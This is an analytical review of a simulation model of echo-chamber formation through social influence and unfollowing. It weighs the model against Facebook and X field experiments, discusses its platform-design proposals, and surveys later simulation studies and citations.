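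Users were 31% more likely to unfollow accounts that didn't spread misinformation than accounts that did. One explanation is that many people who follow a misinformation spreader agree with what it posts, in which case the model would also predict that they keep following it. But people also seem to unfollow only about 0.7% of the accounts that don't spread misinformation each month.

For somebody who follows 432 accounts, the median in Martel and colleagues' 2022 sample, that would be about three unfollowings a month. At that rate, it would take around 12 years to make as many replacements as the person has followed accounts. A user in the calibrated model who keeps seeing discordant messages makes as many replacements as they have followed accounts in about 11 turns, sending only one message per turn. The comparison is rough because it combines figures from two different groups of users,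 but the difference is very large. Unfollowing can change the simulated network much more than it seems to change Twitter's, largely because the simulated users follow so few accounts.

The effects of unfollowing also depend on whom people unfollow. A 2024 preprint, *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, reports two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, in which researchers gave Twitter users an incentive to unfollow highly partisan influencers. These users' feelings towards the other party became 23.5% warmer than the control group's, and the effect lasted at least six months. They also engaged with more accurate news and liked their feeds better.

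This shows that unfollowing can reduce hostility when people drop accounts that encourage it. Simulated users would never unfollow an influencer who posts only things they agree with, but the finding doesn't contradict the model, which makes no prediction about how people feel towards the other side.

### What happens when people see less from their own side

The model's other assumption is that people drift towards the like-minded messages they see. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran the largest relevant experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They recruited 23,377 US adults and, for a randomly chosen half, moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the Facebook feed. The change lasted from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election.

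| Share of posts seen | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The intervention had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and how they felt about the other party. The study was large enough to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations. When people in the treatment group saw like-minded posts, they reacted to them at a higher rate than the control group, which suggests that their preferences hadn't changed.

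The model would predict something similar, so this result doesn't refute it. Simulated users move towards the *average* concordant message, so cutting the number of such messages from six to four leaves the next step about the same, unless the remaining messages have a different average. The extra discordant messages don't affect their opinions. If the participants had already settled near the average of their own camp, as users do late in a simulation, the model would predict almost no change in opinion.

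However, the result would look the same if Facebook posts had no influence on anybody. Nyhan and colleagues point out that a three-month study can't capture the effects of years of use, that persuasion is especially hard during an election, and that *increasing* like-minded content might have had an effect even though reducing it did not. The model predicts more unfollowing when people see more discordant posts, so comparing how many accounts each group dropped would test it better than the attitude surveys do.

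Other experiments have changed people's attitudes by changing what they see in their feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven weeks of the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions in a conservative direction in a 2023 experiment. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that changing how many hostile political posts people saw shifted their feelings towards the other party by two points out of 100. Both results suggest that some influence exists, but neither experiment isolates the effect of like-minded messages.

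### How common echo chambers are

The model predicts that, given enough time, most users will see almost nothing they disagree with. Nyhan and colleagues did not find this among US adults on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Like-minded sources supplied more than three quarters of posts for 20.6% of users and less than a quarter for 23.1%.

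Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States at the time, so even a fifth of them is more than 45 million people. For political posts, the share of users with such one-sided feeds was higher, at 29%, but these posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw. Much of the rest came from people who shared the user's politics but were posting about something else, and it is hard to say whether those posts count as part of an echo chamber.

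Nyhan and colleagues also used a different measure from Sasahara and colleagues. They classified the source of each post, not the opinion in it, and counted what people saw, whereas Sasahara and colleagues define echo chambers by links and opinions. Somebody could belong to a fairly closed group of political retweeters and still have a varied Facebook feed full of relatives and old classmates.

Choices like these explain much of the disagreement about how common echo chambers are. *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, a review of 55 studies, found that every study with clear evidence of echo chambers used digital traces, such as records of who retweeted whom, while those that found none relied on self-reports. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of echo chamber research*, examined 129 studies and also traced the conflicting results to differences in how researchers define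 and measure echo chambers and in which countries and platforms they study.

Sasahara and colleagues' Twitter data are the kind most likely to reveal an echo chamber. They are records of online behavior in a country with two dominant parties, they come from people who used political hashtags just before an election, and they track reposts, which people mostly use to pass on things they like. The two groups in the repost network are real, but they consist of a politically active minority of Twitter users in 2010.

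## What the model implies for platform design, and how later work has used it

Sasahara and colleagues end *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* with four suggestions for social media platforms. Each is based on a simulation result, but they did not simulate any of them as an intervention. They also want user studies first, which is sensible because simulated users accept whatever friend the rules select and cannot be annoyed by warnings.

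### The four proposals

Platforms often suggest accounts that a user's friends already follow, and the first proposal is to do less of this. Following a friend of a friend creates a closed triad, and in the model, choosing new friends from reposts doubled the number of closed triads. This supports the proposal only indirectly, because none of the paper's three rules for choosing new friends specifically selects friends of friends. With fewer triads, users would see fewer repeated messages. If the screen lists each repost separately, a message that two friends repost takes up two of the ten places and counts twice in the average that the user moves towards.

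When platforms do recommend friends of friends, Sasahara and colleagues would like them to favour people with diverse opinions. In their simulations, recommending like-minded accounts made echo chambers form more than twice as fast. But recommending very different accounts may not slow the process, because in the model a new friend can only influence a user if their opinion is within the user's tolerance. A user at 0.10 with a tolerance of 0.4 would listen to a new friend at −0.25, but would ignore one at −0.60 and probably soon unfollow them.

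The third proposal is to offer milder alternatives to unfollowing, such as a snooze button that hides a friend's posts for a while or a way to block certain types of content. It is based on the finding that echo chambers form slowly when users rarely unfollow. Blocking by content seems to suit the model better, because simulated users sometimes unfollow a friend they agree with after that friend reposts something too distant from their own opinion. A filter could hide the repost without ending the connection. Snoozing the friend only postpones the problem unless the two users' opinions have moved closer by the time the snooze ends.

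Finally, a platform could warn users who are about to drop their only source of some kind of information. In the simulations, users see less diverse posts as the network splits, and the split is permanent once the last link between the groups is gone. A user is unlikely to notice that a friend is the last such link, but a platform could detect this by classifying users' posts, and perhaps their politics, which many users would dislike.

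Sasahara and colleagues caution that showing people content they will ignore does not help. In the model, such content can even do harm if it comes from a friend, because the reader may unfollow that friend. A post that the platform inserts would not lead the reader to unfollow anyone, but it wouldn't persuade the reader either.

### Why the measures would delay a split

The simulations end in similar states however users choose their friends. When tolerance is low enough to produce more than one group, the network splits whenever influence strength μ and unfollowing rate q are both above zero. Changing the friend recommendations would therefore affect how fast the network splits and how much repetition users see, but not whether it splits. Snooze buttons and warnings would lower q, but this would only delay the split unless q fell to zero. At zero, users would still form groups with different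 opinions, but the groups would remain connected.

Suppose a user has one friend in the other camp and sees a discordant message from that friend every turn. With q at 0.5, the link lasts two turns on average. If a warning changes the user's mind half the time, q is effectively 0.25 and the link lasts four turns on average. The chance that it survives 20 turns is still about 0.3%.

A delay would matter more if something else counteracted the split in the meantime. In the later models described above, random changes of opinion preserved links between communities, and tolerance that grew with experience led to fewer large groups. People on real platforms also follow new accounts for non-political reasons, and a delay gives them more time to do so.

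It would also help when a dispute has a natural end, as an argument over a local referendum does. If social influence is as weak as in the run fitted to Twitter, the argument might end before the opposing camps have cut ties with each other.

Real ties also break much more slowly than simulated ones. At the rate Ashkinaze and colleagues measured, about 53% of ties would survive ten years. Halving that rate would raise the share to about 73%, which is a worthwhile difference, though it would take years to appear.

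### Sasahara's later work on easing echo chambers

*Echo chambers and the division of political ideologies* (Sasahara, 2021, *Japanese Journal of Electoral Studies*) combined the simulation results with an analysis of social media data. The data suggested that following a few users with opposing political beliefs may make people's information more diverse and weaken echo chambers. The model doesn't support this, since its users would ignore the opponents and eventually unfollow them. People who choose to follow opponents may also have already been more open-minded. But diverse information can be useful even if it changes nobody's opinion, because people learn what the other side thinks.

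From 2019 to 2022, Sasahara led a project with ¥12.3 million in direct funding to develop networking principles that would ease echo chambers and to test them in online experiments. The final report, Sasahara's *エコーチェンバーを緩和するソーシャル・ネットワーキング原理の創出と実証* (2023) ("Development and Validation of Social Networking Principles for Mitigating Echo Chambers"), gives three main results:

- In English and Japanese tweets about vaccines, anti-vaccine users sent far more toxic replies to other groups than those groups sent. They directed the most toxic ones at accounts with many followers, particularly news media.
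- Early in the pandemic, many bots spread unreliable information around Donald Trump's Twitter account.
- In an experiment, 2,480 people rewrote accurate news stories as fake news that others would want to share, changing as little as possible. Their versions contained more angry, negative and exaggerated language.

Sasahara presents these results as a basis for developing a networking principle, though none of them tests one, and suggests that measuring how similarly users write might help. The report also lists talks on two more direct attempts: an experiment that rebuilt users' timelines and a social network called Polyphony.

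Sasahara described Polyphony to a study group at Japan's communications ministry on 11 May 2023. In the slides, *エコーチェンバーとフィルターバブル* (2023) ("Echo chambers and filter bubbles"), Sasahara presents it as a mild way to encourage weak ties. Users post voice recordings, and an algorithm looks for people who are "similar but slightly different" and introduces them through sound. These introductions avoid the main difficulty with recommending diverse friends, because the new friend is likely to be within tolerance. They would have to happen early, though, because once a population with a tolerance of 0.4 has split into camps near −0.5 and +0.5, hardly anyone is left in between to recommend.

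The slides also recommend measures aimed at information itself. Platforms could prompt users to think about accuracy before sharing a post, ask people to reword harmful comments, and teach people to recognize common misinformation tricks before they encounter them. They could also redirect people who search for extremist material to content that rebuts it. Sasahara suggested that trying the echo chamber demo might work like an inoculation, by giving people a harmless experience of an echo chamber. But Sasahara also told the ministry that researchers lack good measurements of how much harm echo chambers do, and that the effects may be small.

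In their 2026 follow-up, Zhao and colleagues, including Sasahara, argue that platforms should limit the intensity of echo chambers instead of trying to eliminate them. Early in a discussion, they suggest, a platform could recommend posts that are diverse but within users' tolerance, and make reposts less visible. Later, when the network has become rigid, they favour recommending accounts that share contacts with the user.

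This nearly reverses the original paper's advice about friends of friends. Zhao and colleagues argue that an algorithm based on shared contacts doesn't select for shared opinions, so it may introduce people to others with different views. One of their results supports the change. When the network sorted by opinion before opinions diverged, recommending posts with similar opinions produced 7% more closed triads than recommending accounts with shared contacts. They acknowledge that the effect of such recommendations on echo chambers remains controversial. They compared the algorithms in separate simulations and did not test switching between them as a discussion develops.

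### Tests of similar measures

In *Analysis of Echo Chamber Formation by Friend Recommendation*, Iwanaga and Tajima (2025) at Kyoto University simulated the effect of friend recommendations on a social network. They started from a real sample of X with 48,000 accounts, 709,000 links and 1.6 million posts, repeatedly added the links that an algorithm recommended, and measured how clearly the network divided into communities.

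All four algorithms that Iwanaga and Tajima tried increased the division. The division accelerated with the two that favour accounts with many shared contacts, but not with the one that matches people by the content of their posts. This difference supports the original advice, but the fourth algorithm, which takes a random walk along follow links, did not accelerate the division either. It also recommended people from a wider range of communities than the content-based algorithm did. A platform might therefore be able to use its network data without simply recommending the accounts with the most shared contacts. The simulated users accept every recommendation, never unfollow anyone and never change their opinions, so the simulation isolates the effect of recommendations but can't show how a network would settle.

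Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested six interventions on a simulated platform with 500 users, who could post, repost and follow others. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, made each user's decisions from a profile based on American survey data. The researchers ran each version of the platform five times, for 10,000 steps each time.

Without any intervention, the index comparing links between and within parties averaged −0.84, which by the usual formula means that about 8% of links crossed party lines. The most successful intervention promoted posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning, and raised this share to about 13%. Promoting posts from the other party had little effect, because users kept engaging with their own side. This fits Sasahara and colleagues' caution about content that people ignore.

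Showing posts from strangers in chronological order, instead of favouring popular posts, cut the most popular user's followers from 203 to 56 on average. It did not reduce partisan sorting, and it strengthened the link between extreme views and influence.

Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users segregated without any unfollowing. If real people do the same, snooze buttons and warnings would miss much of the problem, because people would already have sorted themselves by choosing whom to follow. However, language models may exaggerate how partisan people are, and Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that such models carry social biases. They also treat their results as upper limits on what the measures they tested could achieve. That claim seems too strong for the four measures that changed the feed, since these altered only five of the ten posts on each timeline.

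An experiment with people gave a more hopeful result. The University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you* (2026) describes how 163 participants used simulated social media channels, some with conventional feeds and others with more random ones, and then reacted to statements on topics such as climate change. Participants' beliefs often moved towards the views they saw repeatedly, as in Sasahara and colleagues' model. With more random feeds, this effect weakened and people became more open to differing views.

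The original model cannot reproduce that second finding, because its users have a fixed tolerance. If exposure can increase tolerance, showing people unfamiliar opinions may do more good than Sasahara and colleagues expected. But a study of 163 people using a simulated channel is weak evidence for redesigning a platform. Participants also have less reason than ordinary users to abandon a feed they dislike.

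Where a post appears may matter as well. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed 40-post feeds to 13,835 simulated users, again run by GPT-4o-mini. News made up 1.1% of what these users liked, reposted, commented on or followed. Replacing two random posts with posts from reliable news outlets raised the share to 7.6%, and moving those two posts to the top of the feed raised it to 40.8%.

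The researchers found that adding news had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study of people, but they had no such comparison for moving news to the top. A language model also reads the whole feed at once, so its preference for the first few posts may differ from that of a person scrolling. Readers may already agree with a reliable news story, so the experiment provides little evidence about tolerance for opposing views.

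The field experiments on Facebook and X described earlier did not test friend recommendations, snooze buttons or warnings, so they can't replace the user studies that Sasahara and colleagues asked for.

A measure that works on one platform may also fail on another. Ciampaglia, who co-wrote the original paper, later worked on a simulation of four simplified platforms, described in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared showing the newest posts first with showing the most popular first, and scored the quality of the information users saw from −1 to +1. Popularity ranking made no detectable difference on the Reddit-like platform and raised quality slightly on the Twitter-like one, from 0.423 to 0.482. On the TikTok-like platform, where any post can reach anyone, it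 lowered quality from 0.382 to 0.032. The study did not measure echo chambers, but its results are a reason not to apply advice from a model of follow links to a platform where those links matter much less.

### Citations and popular accounts

Scinapse, an academic search engine, lists 129 citations of *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*. Sasahara's slides from May 2023 list 153, but that count includes citations of the preprint, and indexes also differ in which publications they cover.

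Kataoka and colleagues extend the model to study how echo chambers change when people pass on factual beliefs along with opinions. They cite the original paper as having shown that people create online echo chambers by ignoring opinions far from their own and changing whom they follow, but it supports only the weaker claim that these habits can create echo chambers. For their own study, they introduce a stricter measure, which also requires that members' opinions do not drift apart over time. They point out that the original paper lacks this condition, which is a criticism of how Sasahara and colleagues measured echo chambers, not of the mechanism.

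Their report describes the original model as a realistic representation of Facebook in particular, although Sasahara and colleagues compared it with Twitter. Its formula for opinion change also reverses the role of μ. This makes no difference when μ is 0.5, but when μ is 0.1, a user would close 90% of the gap in opinion instead of 10%. The November 2026 version corrects a coding error that had made all the echo chamber figures in an earlier version wrong, though five of the six hypotheses were still supported.

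Saeed and colleagues also cite the paper and don't dispute its main result either. Two citing papers, one of which shares an author with the original, are too few to show how the field regards the model.

The authors' popular accounts of the model sometimes go further than the paper. Menczer and the psychologist Thomas Hills described the model in Scientific American's *Information Overload Helps Fake News Spread, and Social Media Knows It*, where they called echo chambers "increasingly misinformed". The model can't show this, since its messages are neither true nor false. They also suggested making people spend time, mental effort or a tiny fee to share information. They aimed to reduce low-quality content, but in the model such a measure would amount to lowering the repost rate. Zhao and colleagues' simulations suggest that a lower rate might also make lasting camps less likely.

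Sasahara wrote another account for the Japanese Psychological Association, *SNSの中で“つくられる真実”と“対立する正しさ”* ("Manufactured truth and conflicting ideas of what is right on social media"). It presents the simulation as a sign that echo chambers arise naturally just from using social media, leaving out the conditions, above all low tolerance and a habit of unfollowing people over disagreements. A few lines later, Sasahara says more cautiously that these habits, and platforms that make them easy, may be speeding up the formation of echo chambers.
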